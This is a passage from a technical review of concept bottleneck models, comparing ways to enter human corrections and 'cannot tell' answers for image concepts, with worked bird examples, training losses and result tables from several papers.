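Vandenhirtz and colleagues model all the concepts together, using a multivariate normal distribution over their logits. For each image, their stochastic model predicts the mean logit of every concept. A covariance matrix describes how the logits vary together. One version of the model learns a single matrix for all images, and another, called amortized, predicts a matrix for each image. The model draws logits from the distribution, turns them into zeros and ones, and averages the task predictor's predictions over 100 draws.

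If the person cannot see the wing, nothing needs to be entered for it. The confirmed concepts shift the distribution of its logit, and the model samples from the shifted distribution. When the person confirms concept j, the average logit of a related concept i changes by

(covariance of i and j ÷ variance of j) × (η′ⱼ − μⱼ),

where μⱼ is the average logit that the model had predicted for concept j and η′ⱼ is the logit that the correction assigns to it. The task predictor receives a plain 0 or 1 for the confirmed concept, so the only job of η′ⱼ is to update the others. Doubling its distance from μⱼ doubles the effect on every related concept.

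This makes the percentile rule riskier than in an ordinary model. When a person confirms a concept whose logit is already high, the rule can lower that logit, which also pushes related concepts in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead take the 99% confidence region around the predicted logits and choose the point in it that makes the person's answers most probable. They allow the logit of a confirmed concept to move only towards the person's answer.

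For a single correction, this rule moves the logit by 2.58 standard deviations. Suppose the model predicts a logit of −1 for black underparts, with a standard deviation of 2, and the person confirms them. The correction raises the logit by about 5.15, to about 4.2. If the covariance with the wing's logit is 3, the wing's average logit rises by ¾ × 5.15, or about 3.9.

The shift is 2.58 standard deviations regardless of how confident the model already was. Confirming a concept to which the model had given a 99% probability should barely change its predictions for related concepts, yet they can change as much as they would after an unexpected answer. Park objects that the model updates the other concepts from one chosen logit instead of from the person's answer itself. The exact update would require an integral that has no closed form.

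Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that their rule worked better than percentiles on CUB, but in a wider comparison, Hoffmann and colleagues found that no rule was always best.

Park also criticises the model for using a biased estimate, in training, of how probable the true concepts are. The model takes the logarithm of an average over samples, which tends to be lower than the logarithm of the true average. With a single sample that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the expected logarithm is −1.20, whereas the logarithm of the true average, 0.5, is −0.69. Using more samples reduces the bias.

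A model already in use can gain these correlations without full retraining. Hoffmann and colleagues froze a trained hard model and trained only an added module that predicts the covariance. This took about 12 minutes, compared with more than two hours to train a stochastic model from scratch. On CUB, the added module raised the area under the accuracy curve from 0.955 to 0.968. The model trained from scratch reached 0.967, though it improved faster over the first few corrections. Switching the module off restores the original predictions, which could matter for a medical model that a regulator has already approved.

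*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to hybrid models by including the additional unlabelled values in the same normal distribution, so a confirmed concept can update them too. On CUB with only 22 concepts, the model identified 68.2% of the birds before any correction and over 90% once all 22 concepts were correct. A stochastic model without the additional values identified 49.0% before any correction. A correction may still barely change the additional values if they are related to the concepts mainly through their predicted averages, because the covariance is then small.

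### Energy functions

In *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024) train networks to give each combination of image, concepts and species an energy, a number that is low when the three fit together. One network compares the image with the species, another compares the image with each concept, and a third compares the concepts with one another and with the species. The energies can be converted into probabilities, including the probability of the remaining concepts given the ones a person has confirmed, so correcting "yellow breast" can also correct "yellow belly".

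To make an ordinary prediction, the model searches for the combination of concepts and species with the lowest total energy. It lets each value vary between 0 and 1 during the search and rounds at the end. The result is the single best combination, not an average. In the Black Tern example, the wing is 70% likely to be black, so choosing the likelier value means entering 1. The probability of Black Tern then becomes 0.95, when it should be 0.75.

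### Latent classes

Park's latent-class model describes each image as a mixture of typical concept combinations, such as "black wings and a black body". The model learns these combinations, or latent classes, from the concept labels. Nobody labels the classes themselves, and they need not match species. One class in the bird model contains several blackbirds, a crow and an ani, all uniformly black.

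For each image, the model predicts a weight πₖ for every latent class k and a probability pₖⱼ that concept j is present if the image belongs to that class. Within a class, the concepts are independent. The probability that concept j is present is the weighted average Σₖ πₖpₖⱼ.

When a person confirms some concepts, the model multiplies each class's weight by the probability of those answers in that class, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The probabilities within each class stay the same. This update applies Bayes' rule exactly. It doesn't require choosing a logit, and the order of the answers doesn't affect the result.

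Suppose the model has two latent classes for the photograph with the hidden wing.

| | Dark birds | Pale birds |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the answer | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Probability of black underparts | 84% | 4% |
| Probability of black wings | 90% | 10% |
| Weight after "black underparts: present" | 75% | 25% |

Before we learn that the underparts are black, the probability of a black wing is 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.1, or 0.2. Multiplying the class weights by the probabilities of black underparts gives 0.105 and 0.035, a ratio of three to one. The probability of a black wing is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. Averaging the predictions for the two possible wing values with this weight gives the Black Tern a probability of 0.75.

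Only the weights are exact, because the model estimates the final answer by sampling, with ten draws for each latent class. Even the weights are exact only given what the model has learned, so they will be wrong if it has learned incorrectly which concepts occur together.

### Results and costs on birds and small photographs

Park trained the competing models on the same image networks and simulated a person who corrects the most uncertain concept first. The table shows each model's percent accuracy, averaged over the whole sequence of corrections.

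| Model | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, independent concepts | 96.0 | 81.9 | 45.2 |
| Stochastic, one matrix for all images | 97.6 | 82.5 | 47.6 |
| Stochastic, amortized | 98.0 | 83.0 | 48.5 |
| Energy-based | 86.3 | 75.3 | 33.3 |
| Latent-class | 99.3 | 84.5 | 51.0 |

Averages over more than a hundred corrections make the early differences between the models hard to see, and these matter most to a person who will make only a few corrections. After five corrections on CUB, the latent-class model classified 96.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.5% for the stochastic model and 76.8% for the hard model.

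Those five corrections probably help so much because CUB's concept labels are assigned by species. Park's bird model has 200 latent classes, enough to represent every species' labels, so a few corrections can nearly determine the other 107 concepts. On the CIFAR datasets, where CLIP labelled each image separately, the latent-class model led the amortized stochastic model by 1.5 and 2.6 points.

Part of the latent-class model's lead on CIFAR-10 comes from an extra training loss rather than from the weights. Park trained the model's task predictor on true concepts as well as predicted ones, and the competitors in the table lacked this loss. When every model was trained with it, the latent-class model scored 84.5 and the amortized stochastic model 84.0. Without it, the stochastic model was slightly ahead, at 83.0 against 82.7. Exact updating may therefore be a small improvement over the normal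 approximation on that dataset, but both clearly beat treating concepts as independent.

The difference in computing time and model size is much larger. The latent-class model took 1 to 3 milliseconds to enter ten corrections for each of 512 images, while the amortized stochastic model took 0.7 to 1.2 seconds because it has to solve an optimization problem for every image. With 900 concepts, the concept-handling part of the stochastic model had 104 million parameters, since its covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of concepts, compared with 243,000 for the latent-class model. Park ran this comparison with 10 latent classes, and training becomes slower as the number of classes grows.

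A latent class model needs enough labels to learn its classes. When Park removed 70% of the training labels, the amortized stochastic model was more accurate than the latent class model on CUB before corrections (67.3% against 65.6%), and both stochastic models responded better to corrections on CIFAR-100.

The same classes can also be used to update the mixing weights of a concept embedding model. On CUB, this raised the average accuracy over the sequence of corrections from 87.5% to 99.3%. The model still mixes vectors, so it averages the inputs to its label predictor rather than the predictions for each value the concept could take.

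All these tests simulate a person who knows every concept they are asked about, so none of them measures what happens when the person answers "cannot tell". The tests do show that spreading a correction to related concepts helps, which is indirect evidence for using updated weights when a part is hidden.

### Realigning the other concepts

Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, spread corrections to other concepts without modelling probabilities. They add a small neural network that takes the model's predictions, with the values a person has confirmed substituted in, and revises the predictions for the remaining concepts while keeping the confirmed values fixed. They train the network by simulating corrections one at a time and penalising errors in the revised concepts, and the original model can stay frozen.

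On CUB, an ordinary sequential model needed about 16 corrected concept groups to reach its final accuracy of 93.9% with the network, and about 24 without it. On AwA2, reaching 98% took 12 corrections with the network and 19 without it. The gain was smaller on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where the eight concepts used contain too little information about the answer for the model to reach 38% accuracy, even when all of them are correct.

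For a hidden wing, q could also come from the revised prediction. Singhi and colleagues pass this prediction straight to the task predictor as a number, but it could instead be used to weight the two answers in an average. The network that revises predictions adapts to the order of corrections in its training. When corrections came in random order, a network trained with the most uncertain concepts corrected first did less well than one trained on random corrections. A person who skips every hidden part creates a similar mismatch, because the simulated person in training never skips anything.

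### When the person is only fairly sure

The same reasoning applies to a person whose answers might be wrong. Park simulated this by reversing each answer with 20% probability, then compared trusting every answer with allowing for the errors. For the hard model, allowing for errors meant entering 0.8 for "present" and 0.2 for "absent". On CUB, this lowered the average accuracy from 83.0% to 75.5%.

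The entries of 0.2 probably explain the drop, because they replace the model's prediction instead of being combined with it. Suppose the model gives a crest a probability of 5%, and a person who is right 80% of the time says there is none. By Bayes' rule the probability should fall to 1.3%, but entering 0.2 raises it to 20%. With about a hundred absent concepts per bird, entries of 0.2 would eventually give each sampled bird some 20 features it does not have.

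The latent-class model combines the two sources. It multiplies the class weights by the probability that an error-prone person would give each answer, so an answer that conflicts with all the others has little effect. This raised its average accuracy from 82.3% to 93.7%. On CIFAR-10, where entering 0.8 and 0.2 did help the hard model, the latent-class model was still the most accurate.

### When the weights are wrong

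Marginalizing cannot correct a bad estimate of q. If the model has misidentified the species and predicts 0.03 for the hidden wing concept, as in the earlier example, averaging with that weight gives the Black Tern a probability of 0.29, barely more than the 0.27 from entering zero. Updating the weight with the confirmed black underparts helps only if the model has learned that the two concepts occur together and its mistaken prediction is not too confident.

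Spreading a correction to other concepts can also introduce errors. In Marcou and colleagues' tests on AwA2, the first corrections slightly lowered the overall accuracy of the predicted concepts, and accuracy recovered only as more concepts were corrected.

The weights are least likely to be good for concepts that the concept predictor cannot recognise, and in some designs even a definite answer about such a concept has little effect. *Measuring What Matters* found this small effect in a model that replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". Training matches these vectors to the concept predictor, so the two vectors were nearly identical for a concept the predictor could not recognise.

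You can check whether the weight matters before relying on it by entering the hidden concept first as present and then as absent. If the same species comes out on top both times, it also comes out on top in any average of the two. In the Black Tern example, the model gives the Black Tern a probability of 0.95 with a black wing and 0.27 without one, so the weight matters. The Black Tern is the more likely answer only if the chance of a black wing is above about 34%.

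## Training the model so that corrections behave consistently

Developers can train the model on the kinds of input that corrections will produce, instead of fitting the entered value to a finished model. A person who corrects five of 112 concepts gives the task predictor a mix of five true values and 107 predictions. Standard training doesn't include such mixes, because independent training uses only true values, and sequential and joint training use only predictions. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says that sequential training avoids the mismatch between training and testing that affects independent training, but this is true only until someone makes a correction.

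Minimal models (Almudévar and colleagues) and training on uncertain labels (Collins and colleagues) change what an entry means. Most of the following schemes keep the usual entries and instead train the task predictor on different combinations of true and predicted values.

### Random corrections

Concept embedding models use the simplest scheme, called RandInt. For each training image, it replaces some of the predicted concept probabilities with the true labels before computing the task loss. In the MixCEM model by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, each probability has a 25% chance of being replaced. The task predictor therefore often receives a pure "present" or "absent" vector alongside mixtures weighted by predictions, as it will when a person corrects a few concepts.

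Correcting each concept with a fixed 25% chance trains the model on only a narrow range of correction counts. With 112 concepts chosen independently, RandInt corrects 28 per image on average and almost always between 14 and 42. It practically never corrects only five, although a person is more likely to correct that few.

*Learning to Receive Help* raises two other objections to RandInt. RandInt penalises a wrong answer equally whether the model has received one correction or fifty, so training gives the model no particular incentive to improve as it receives more corrections. It also treats every concept as equally likely to be corrected, although a sensible procedure would correct the most useful concepts first.

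### Learning which concept to ask about

The intervention-aware embedding model in *Learning to Receive Help* addresses both objections by simulating a session with a person for each training image:

1. It corrects each concept with a probability of 25%, as in RandInt.
2. It draws a number T of further corrections, with an upper limit that varies between 2 and 6 over the course of training.
3. A small additional network, the policy, chooses the next concept to correct, using the current concept vectors and a record of which concepts already have true values. It repeats this T times.
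4. The model predicts the answer before and after these T corrections, and the loss penalises errors in both predictions.

The later prediction counts for more. If L₀ is the task loss before the T corrections and L_T the loss after them, the combined loss is

(L₀ + γᵀL_T) / (1 + γᵀ),

with γ usually set to 1.1. After one correction the second prediction has 52% of the weight, and after six it has 64%.

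The policy learns by imitating Skyline, the ideal policy from Collins and colleagues' tests. Skyline needs the true labels, which are available during training. The learned policy can suggest which concept to ask about at test time without those labels.

*Learning to Receive Help* reports that these models gained much more from corrections than earlier designs and remained competitive without any. In a later comparison by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, however, the intervention-aware model was less accurate before correction. It identified 73.3% of the birds in CUB, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary concept embedding model. Its concept predictions were also worse. Given one photograph with a concept and one without, it scored the one with the concept higher about 84% of the time, compared with 90% for the ordinary model.

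### Fine-tuning an ordinary network

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply the same idea to networks that have no concept entries to overwrite. They first train a probe, a small model that predicts the concepts from the network's activations at one of its middle layers. This requires concept labels only for a small validation set. When a person supplies concept values, the method searches for new activations z′ that minimise

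λ × (the probe's error on the person's values) + (the distance between z′ and the original activations).

The remaining layers then compute the answer from z′. The search removes the need to choose a number to enter, but choosing λ raises a similar problem. If the probe outputs a probability, that probability can always get a little closer to 1, so λ determines how far setting a concept to "present" pushes the activations, much as the chosen percentile does in a logit model.

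Laguna and colleagues define a model's intervenability as its average task loss before an edit minus its average loss after it. Fine-tuning then minimises

(1 − β) × (loss of the ordinary answer) + β × (loss of the answer after the edit).

With β = 1, the researchers update only the layers after the edited one, so the activations remain usable for other tasks. Fine-tuning made edits much more effective, and the fine-tuned chest x-ray classifiers responded better to corrections than concept bottleneck models did. The formula doesn't specify which values to enter during training, so they can be true labels or what a particular person believes.

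### Penalising mistakes after every concept is corrected

Espinosa Zarlenga proposes a simpler loss that needs no policy or simulated session. For each training image, the method replaces all the predicted concepts with their true values, recomputes the answer and adds the resulting task loss, called the intervention loss or L_int, to the usual training losses. This requires one more pass through the task predictor, which lengthened the training of a concept embedding model by about 10%. As the weight of L_int grows, the training of the task predictor approaches independent training.

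The loss can make a model respond to corrections even without training on concept prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 internal values of an ordinary bird classifier and overwrote them with true concept labels when computing L_int. No other part of the training connected those values to the concepts. After training, corrections improved the model's answers, and the 22 values had come to resemble their concepts. They ranked a photograph with the concept above one without it 81% of the time.

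Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that this happens because neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution. If a true label will sometimes appear in a particular position, using that position for the concept is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

The loss also changes how hybrid models use their concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species in a hybrid model and in an independently trained model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five with the loss and 2.0 without it. Two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.5.

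However, L_int is computed only on the model's answer after all 112 concepts have been corrected. Few people will correct that many, and the loss doesn't directly constrain the answer after, for example, three corrections.

### How correcting a real mistake can make the answer worse

Verghese and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intervention harm, both of which are increases in average task loss. Endpoint harm remains after every labelled concept has been corrected, while partial harm occurs when only some have been corrected.

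Verghese and colleagues examine two conditions that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for leakage to be harmless in models with additional unlabelled values. Sufficiency requires the additional values to contain whatever the image reveals about the answer beyond the true concepts. Localisation requires the information that a concept provides about the answer to be in that concept's own entry. They prove that correcting a concept can cause arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

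Their construction needs one labelled concept and one missing concept, such as "black wing" and "crest". Suppose the answer is a score that adds 1 point for a black wing and 10 for a crest. The model has one additional value, which is 0 if the crest matches the *predicted* wing entry (both present or both absent) and 1 otherwise. The task predictor can always work out whether there is a crest by comparing this value with the wing entry.

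Suppose a bird has a black wing and no crest, but the model wrongly predicts that the wing is not black. The additional value is 0 because both entries are "absent". The task predictor correctly infers that there is no crest and outputs 0, when the right answer is 1. A person then corrects the wing entry to "present". The additional value is still 0, which now implies that the crest is present too, so the output becomes 11 and the error grows from 1 to 10.

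If the model gets the wing wrong in 5% of photographs and a person corrects every mistake, each correction makes the answer worse, and the average squared error rises from 0.05 to 5. The harm is unlimited only because the points for the crest are unlimited. Relative to the variance of the answers, the harm stays below four times the error rate, or 20% here, so it shrinks as mistakes about the concept become rarer.

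The additional value could instead have recorded the crest directly. The error before any correction would have been the same, but correcting the wing would then have given exactly the right answer. Ordinary training does not favor either encoding, because it measures the error only before corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga had already cautioned that the two conditions do not guarantee useful corrections, since the result also depends on how the task predictor uses its inputs.

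### Penalising each harmful step

To prevent partial harm, Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that raises the task loss. Training picks a set S of concepts that already have their true values and one further concept i, then computes

max(0, loss with S and i corrected − loss with only S corrected).

The penalty is zero if the extra correction helps or changes nothing. It applies to each training image separately, so a correction that helps on average still incurs a penalty for the images whose predictions it makes worse.

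For each batch of images, the training procedure samples five such steps. It draws the size of S uniformly from zero to one less than the number of concepts, then picks that many concepts at random. The first correction therefore gets as much training as the last, unlike in RandInt.

The monotonic loss adjusts the task predictor and the additional values but cannot directly change the concept predictions. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by distorting those predictions, and concept error did rise without this restriction in tests on artificial data. The monotonic loss must also be combined with L_int, because a model that ignored its concepts would have no monotonic penalty, as no correction would change its answer. On the artificial data, the monotonic loss alone reduced endpoint harm less than L_int did.

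The main test used CUB and the 80 sets of 50 concepts described earlier. For each set, Verghese and colleagues trained three hybrid models with 32 additional values: one with neither loss, one with L_int, and one with both. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and measured the average loss on the test photographs after each correction. For the models trained with neither loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. For those trained with L_int alone, correcting all 50 lowered it by 0.0019, so endpoint harm disappeared but partial harm remained.

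| | L_int only | L_int and monotonic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correction orders with at least one harmful state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest partial harm found, averaged over concept sets | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Accuracy before corrections | 78.2% | 78.1% |

About half the orders still contain a harmful state, partly because the test is strict. An order counts as harmful if the average loss exceeds its starting value by more than 0.00000001 after any of the 49 partial corrections. Many single corrections probably change the average loss very little, especially near the start, and a tiny change can easily be an increase. The training penalty also covers only a sample of the possible steps, and it competes with the other losses.

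The remaining harm is very small on average. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right species, so an increase of 0.0004 is equivalent to lowering that probability from 50% to 49.98%. Even the increase of 0.0054 found with L_int alone would lower it only to 49.73%. But these are averages over 2,374 photographs, and a correction could still do much more harm to the prediction for one of them.

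Training with both losses made the concept predictions slightly worse, raising their mean squared error from 0.141 with neither loss to 0.146. L_int alone raised it to 0.156. Verghese and colleagues also point out that random orders differ from the orders a person would follow, and that some randomly corrected vectors describe implausible birds. A developer who knows which concepts people will check first could train more often on orders that begin with those concepts.

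### What these schemes teach a model about "cannot tell"

These training methods mostly simulate a person who knows the true value of every concept they are asked about. With class-level labels, the simulated person even gives the typical wing colour of a bird whose wing is out of the frame. Verghese and colleagues used the labels that workers gave each photograph, but those labels also mark hidden parts as present or absent.

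Such training can still make it safer to leave a hidden concept uncorrected. The task predictor learns to combine corrected entries with predicted ones, such as a corrected value for a bird's head and a predicted value for its wing. But it does not learn that the wing prediction is less reliable when the wing is hidden.

The intervention formula in *Learning to Receive Help* uses 0.5 as a placeholder for every concept that the person has not corrected. This 0.5 does not represent an unknown value, because the formula multiplies it by zero and keeps the model's prediction. The policy receives a record of which concepts have been corrected, but the task predictor does not. The record has no entry for a reply of "cannot tell", so the policy may suggest the same concept again.

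### Training an "unknown" entry

A model can learn a third state, "unknown", if some training examples contain it. The simplest method is to take true concept vectors, replace some entries with a code for "unknown", and train the task predictor to predict the species from the rest. Given enough data and flexibility, it will learn the probability of each species given the known concepts. Marginalizing over the unknown concepts with the right weights would give the same probabilities, so the trained predictor doesn't need a separate averaging step. In the earlier example of a bird with black underparts and a hidden wing, it would learn to give the Black Tern a probability of 75%.

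An unknown concept could be entered as a number that no known concept uses, but a linear task predictor's scores for "absent" and "present" would still determine its score for that number. A separate missing-value flag, set to 1 when the concept is unknown and 0 otherwise, removes this restriction because it has its own weight.

In the earlier example of two species, hidden wings and wings that are not black were both entered as 0, so the best prediction for a 0 was a 33% chance of a Black Tern. With a flag for hidden wings, the model can predict the correct probability in all three cases. A constant of −2.2, a weight of 4.4 for "black wing" and a weight of 2.2 for the flag give 90% for a black wing, 10% for a wing that is not black and 50% for a hidden wing. If one species' wings were hidden more often, the flag's weight could reflect that too.

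In an embedding model, the third state could be a learned "unknown" vector next to the vectors for "present" and "absent". *LimiX* (2025), a model for tabular data, uses such a vector for missing cells. It also hides cells during training in patterns that match those of missing values in real data. For birds, that would mean hiding all twelve wing concepts at once instead of scattered single concepts.

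In a strict bottleneck, the task predictor never receives the photograph, so its input is the same whether a branch hid the wing or the developer deleted the wing concepts. Deleting the concepts for randomly chosen body parts is therefore enough, provided that the chance of a part being hidden does not depend on the species or on the concept's value. If it does, the developer can use CUB's visibility records to choose which parts to delete.

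In *General Multi-label Image Classification with Transformers*, Lanchantin, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test of training a model with an "unknown" state on bird concepts. Their model, C-Tran, takes in image features and one vector for each label. It adds a state vector to each label's vector. The state vector is learned for "present" and "absent" and fixed at zero for "unknown". For every training image, they made between 25% and 100% of the labels unknown, gave the model the true state of the others, and trained it to predict the unknown ones. On CUB, the labels were the 200 species and the usual 112 concepts.

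| Concept groups known, out of 28 | Concept bottleneck model | C-Tran |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 90.0% |
| 15 | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| 20 | 97.5% | 98.0% |

Only part of C-Tran's advantage comes from the third state. It is not a strict bottleneck, since it can also predict the species directly from the photograph, and it was already 3.7 percentage points ahead with no concepts known. A test on news photographs isolates the effect of the training better. When the model was trained without known labels, giving it half of the labels at test time raised its score only from 16.9 to 17.1, but when it was trained with them, the score rose from 18.1 to 35.5. On a collection of everyday scenes with 80 labels, the same training made little difference.

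In C-Tran, "unknown" also means "not asked" more than "cannot tell". Lanchantin and colleagues chose the unknown labels at random, so the photograph often clearly showed a feature marked unknown, and the model learned to look for it there. *Multi-Label Retinal Disease Classification using Transformers* (2022) reuses the design for eye diseases, coding absent as −1, unknown as 0 and present as 1, but it marks every label as unknown at inference, so nobody supplies any known labels.

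Other models learn to work with missing concepts without a state for "cannot tell". *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) orders the concepts by usefulness and trains the model to predict from the first few, however many that is. This prepares the model for concepts missing from the end of the list, but not from the middle. For their tests of MixCEM, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a separate network that predicts the answer from the corrected concepts alone. They used it only as a minimum standard for corrections on noisy images, but such a network could also provide the answer when a person does not trust the model's remaining predictions.

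Unknown labels also need care when training the concept predictor. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* compares labelling concepts that nobody had checked in a training image as absent with leaving them out of the loss. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 81.9% and 81.4% respectively, but the model trained with unchecked concepts left out scored an average of 106 more of them per image above 0.5. The paper does not establish that these additional concepts were present, but it recommends leaving unchecked concepts out of the loss because they are not known to be absent.

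### A separate input for uncertainty

*ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each concept two numbers, a probability p and an uncertainty u between 0 and 1. A person who cannot see the wing can raise the uncertainty of the wing concepts to 1 without changing their probabilities. The model then revises those probabilities using the other concepts.

To make the revision, ReCBM learns which concepts occur together, which imply others, and which exclude each other. For each concept, it combines the evidence from related concepts into a proposed probability, then moves the current value part of the way towards it. It repeats this five or ten times, depending on the dataset. A concept with u = 1 does not influence the others, and a high u lets a concept's own value change more.

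Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the concepts and to report high uncertainty where it is likely to be wrong. In the second, the researchers replace a random 10% of the concept entries with the opposite of their true labels and set their uncertainty, u, to 1. The model learns to restore the right values from the remaining concepts. For an entry with no information, the researchers use p = 0.5 and u = 1.

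The task predictor receives only the revised probabilities, not the uncertainties. ReCBM therefore turns "cannot tell" into an estimate based on the other concepts, rather than a separate "unknown" value. A nonlinear task predictor can still distort the result, because ReCBM enters that estimate as a single number instead of averaging the predictor's outputs with the concept present and absent.

Sui and colleagues tested the model on CUB, on images of white blood cells and on an artificial dataset. They replaced a growing share of the concepts, from none to all, with either the neutral entry or the opposite of the model's prediction. The table shows accuracy averaged over all shares and all three datasets.

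| | ReCBM | Ordinary joint model | Ordinary independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, with missing entries | 86.6% | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| Answer, with missing entries | 73.7% | 70.5% | 66.5% |
| Answer, with reversed entries | 57.6% | 28.6% | 28.7% |

When entries are missing, ReCBM recovers the concepts much better than the ordinary models, but its answers are only about three percentage points better than the joint model's. The gap is larger for reversed entries, but ReCBM received an uncertainty of 1 for every reversed entry, which marked it as unreliable. The ordinary models have no input for that information.

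In another test, the researchers reversed some of the predictions and then changed only the uncertainties. Accuracy improved on all three datasets as they changed more of them. According to the main text, they only marked wrong entries as uncertain, but according to the appendix, they also marked some correct entries as certain. That would give the model more help than a person does by answering "cannot tell".

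Marking an entry as uncertain reduces its effect on the answer but does not eliminate it. Sui and colleagues selected concepts likely to switch the answer to a particular wrong class, then made the same edits with u = 0 (certain) and u = 1 (maximally uncertain). With five edits on CUB, the answer switched in 80% of cases at u = 0 and 30% at u = 1. On the blood cells, it still switched in 85% of cases at u = 1.

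The revision starts from the entered probability, so that value affects the result. Suppose the model predicts 0.97 for a hidden black wing, the other concepts suggest 0.7, and each of five revisions closes 30% of the remaining gap. The result is about 0.75, whereas starting from 0.03 would give about 0.59. If a person has no reason to trust the wing prediction, setting the probability to 0.5 and the uncertainty to 1 would reduce this influence. Sui and colleagues use this combination for missing concepts.

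Sui and colleagues simulated all the missing and unreliable entries, chose most of them at random, and involved no human participants. A branch in front of a bird's wing would be harder to handle because it would make all twelve wing concepts uncertain at once. None of them could help restore the others, so the model would have to infer the wing from the rest of the bird.

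## Testing whether the chosen values work

A developer can check intervention values in four steps, using labelled images held out from training. Ideally, the developer chooses the values on half of these images and tests them on the other half.

| Step | Faults it detects | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm concepts that the model already has right | Values on the wrong scale, reliance on leakage | Share of right answers that become wrong |
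| 2. Correct one, several and all concepts | Harm partway through a session, corrections that do nothing | Accuracy after each correction, share of corrections that hurt |
| 3. Mark concepts as unknown | "Cannot tell" acting as evidence for some answers | Calibration and accuracy |
| 4. Repeat with people who make mistakes | Gains that depend on perfect answers | All three measures, compared with making no corrections |

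The share of corrections that hurt matters because accuracy can rise even when many right answers become wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* raised accuracy on CUB from 76.5% to 83.2% by adding a fixed amount to the scores of concepts labelled as present. The edits fixed about 828 wrong answers and spoiled about 440 right ones, for a net gain of 388 photographs.

Checking calibration can reveal faults that don't change which species the model chooses. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 75% probability are right about 75% of the time. In the earlier example of a bird with black underparts and a hidden wing, entering 0.7 gave the Black Tern a probability of 86%, and averaging over the two possible answers gave it 75%. The model chooses the Black Tern either way, so the two treatments are equally accurate. If 75% is the correct probability, the average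 logarithmic loss is 0.60 for the first treatment and 0.56 for the second.

### Step 1: confirming correct predictions

The first test is to enter true values for concepts that the model has already predicted correctly. The model's final answers should not change, especially where it was already confident about the concept. Confirming a less confident prediction, such as 0.6, adds some evidence and so can change the answer. Shin and colleagues used this test to show that entering zeros for hidden parts does harm.

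*Measuring What Matters* runs a version of this test on its fictional robots, which are either Glorps or Drents. A program generates each robot, so its true concepts are known. In the main tests, features such as a round head and pointed feet make a robot more likely to be a Glorp, while knees and elbows make it less likely. The models see images only 32 pixels wide and cannot recognise knees in them better than chance.

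For this test, the researchers entered the model's own predictions, rounded to "present" or "absent", and then repeated the corrections with true values. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, among the robots they corrected. The first four models use the seven concepts chosen from the true rule, and the last uses concepts written by a language model.

| Model | Own rounded predictions | True values |
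|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Concept embedding | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Probabilistic | −15.3 | +3.2 |
| Energy-based | −11.2 | −1.6 |
| Label-free | −7.8 | −7.8 |

The standard model passes the test. The embedding model loses accuracy when its own predictions replace its mixed vectors, but true values raise its accuracy above the original level. The label-free model loses exactly as much accuracy with true values as with its own predictions.

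The paper attributes the label-free model's loss to leakage. But its corrections used the 5th and 95th percentiles of each concept's training scores, so badly matched values could also contribute. Repeating the test with each state's median score would help separate the two explanations, if labels are available to compute the medians.

### Corrections that do nothing

A model whose answers don't change when concepts are corrected would pass the first test perfectly. A developer should also enter each concept as present and then as absent on the same images, and record how much the answer's probability changes. If it barely changes for a concept that should matter, correcting that concept is useless.

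The probabilistic model in *Measuring What Matters* learns nearly identical vectors for "present" and "absent" when the detector cannot recognise a concept, because training fits the vectors to the detector's output. Correcting such a concept therefore replaces the vector computed from the image with one that carries almost no information about whether the concept is present.

The effect is clearest in a test where a robot's type depends on only three concepts, two of which the detector cannot recognise. Glorps make up 87.5% of the robots, and the probabilistic model classifies every robot as a Glorp. When up to one concept per robot was corrected without error, its accuracy stayed at 87.5%, while the standard model's accuracy rose from 83.9% to 95.2%. With up to three corrections, the probabilistic model's accuracy was still 87.2%.

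The embedding model also uses vectors for "present" and "absent", but its accuracy rose from 86.4% to 93.2% with up to one correction. Its training includes random corrections, so errors in the final answer push the two vectors apart even when the detector cannot recognise the concept.

### Step 2: correcting one, some and all concepts

An intervention curve should show accuracy after every correction, because accuracy can be poor after the first few corrections even if it is high after the last. *Measuring What Matters* measured accuracy when up to one, three or all of each robot's concepts were corrected. The corrections came from the true labels, a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept, or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model from 2025.

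A program chose the concepts whose correction was most likely to change the answer. It skipped any robot for which the estimated chance of a change was 20% or less, so "all" in the table means every concept of the remaining robots. The figures are percentages of all test robots, and the tests used the seven concepts from the true rule.

| Corrections | Standard | Embedding | Probabilistic | Energy-based |
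|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 84.2 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Perfect, up to one | 91.8 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 85.0 |
| Perfect, up to three | 91.8 | 89.3 | 88.2 | 85.4 |
| Perfect, all | 92.0 | 89.2 | 90.2 | 91.0 |
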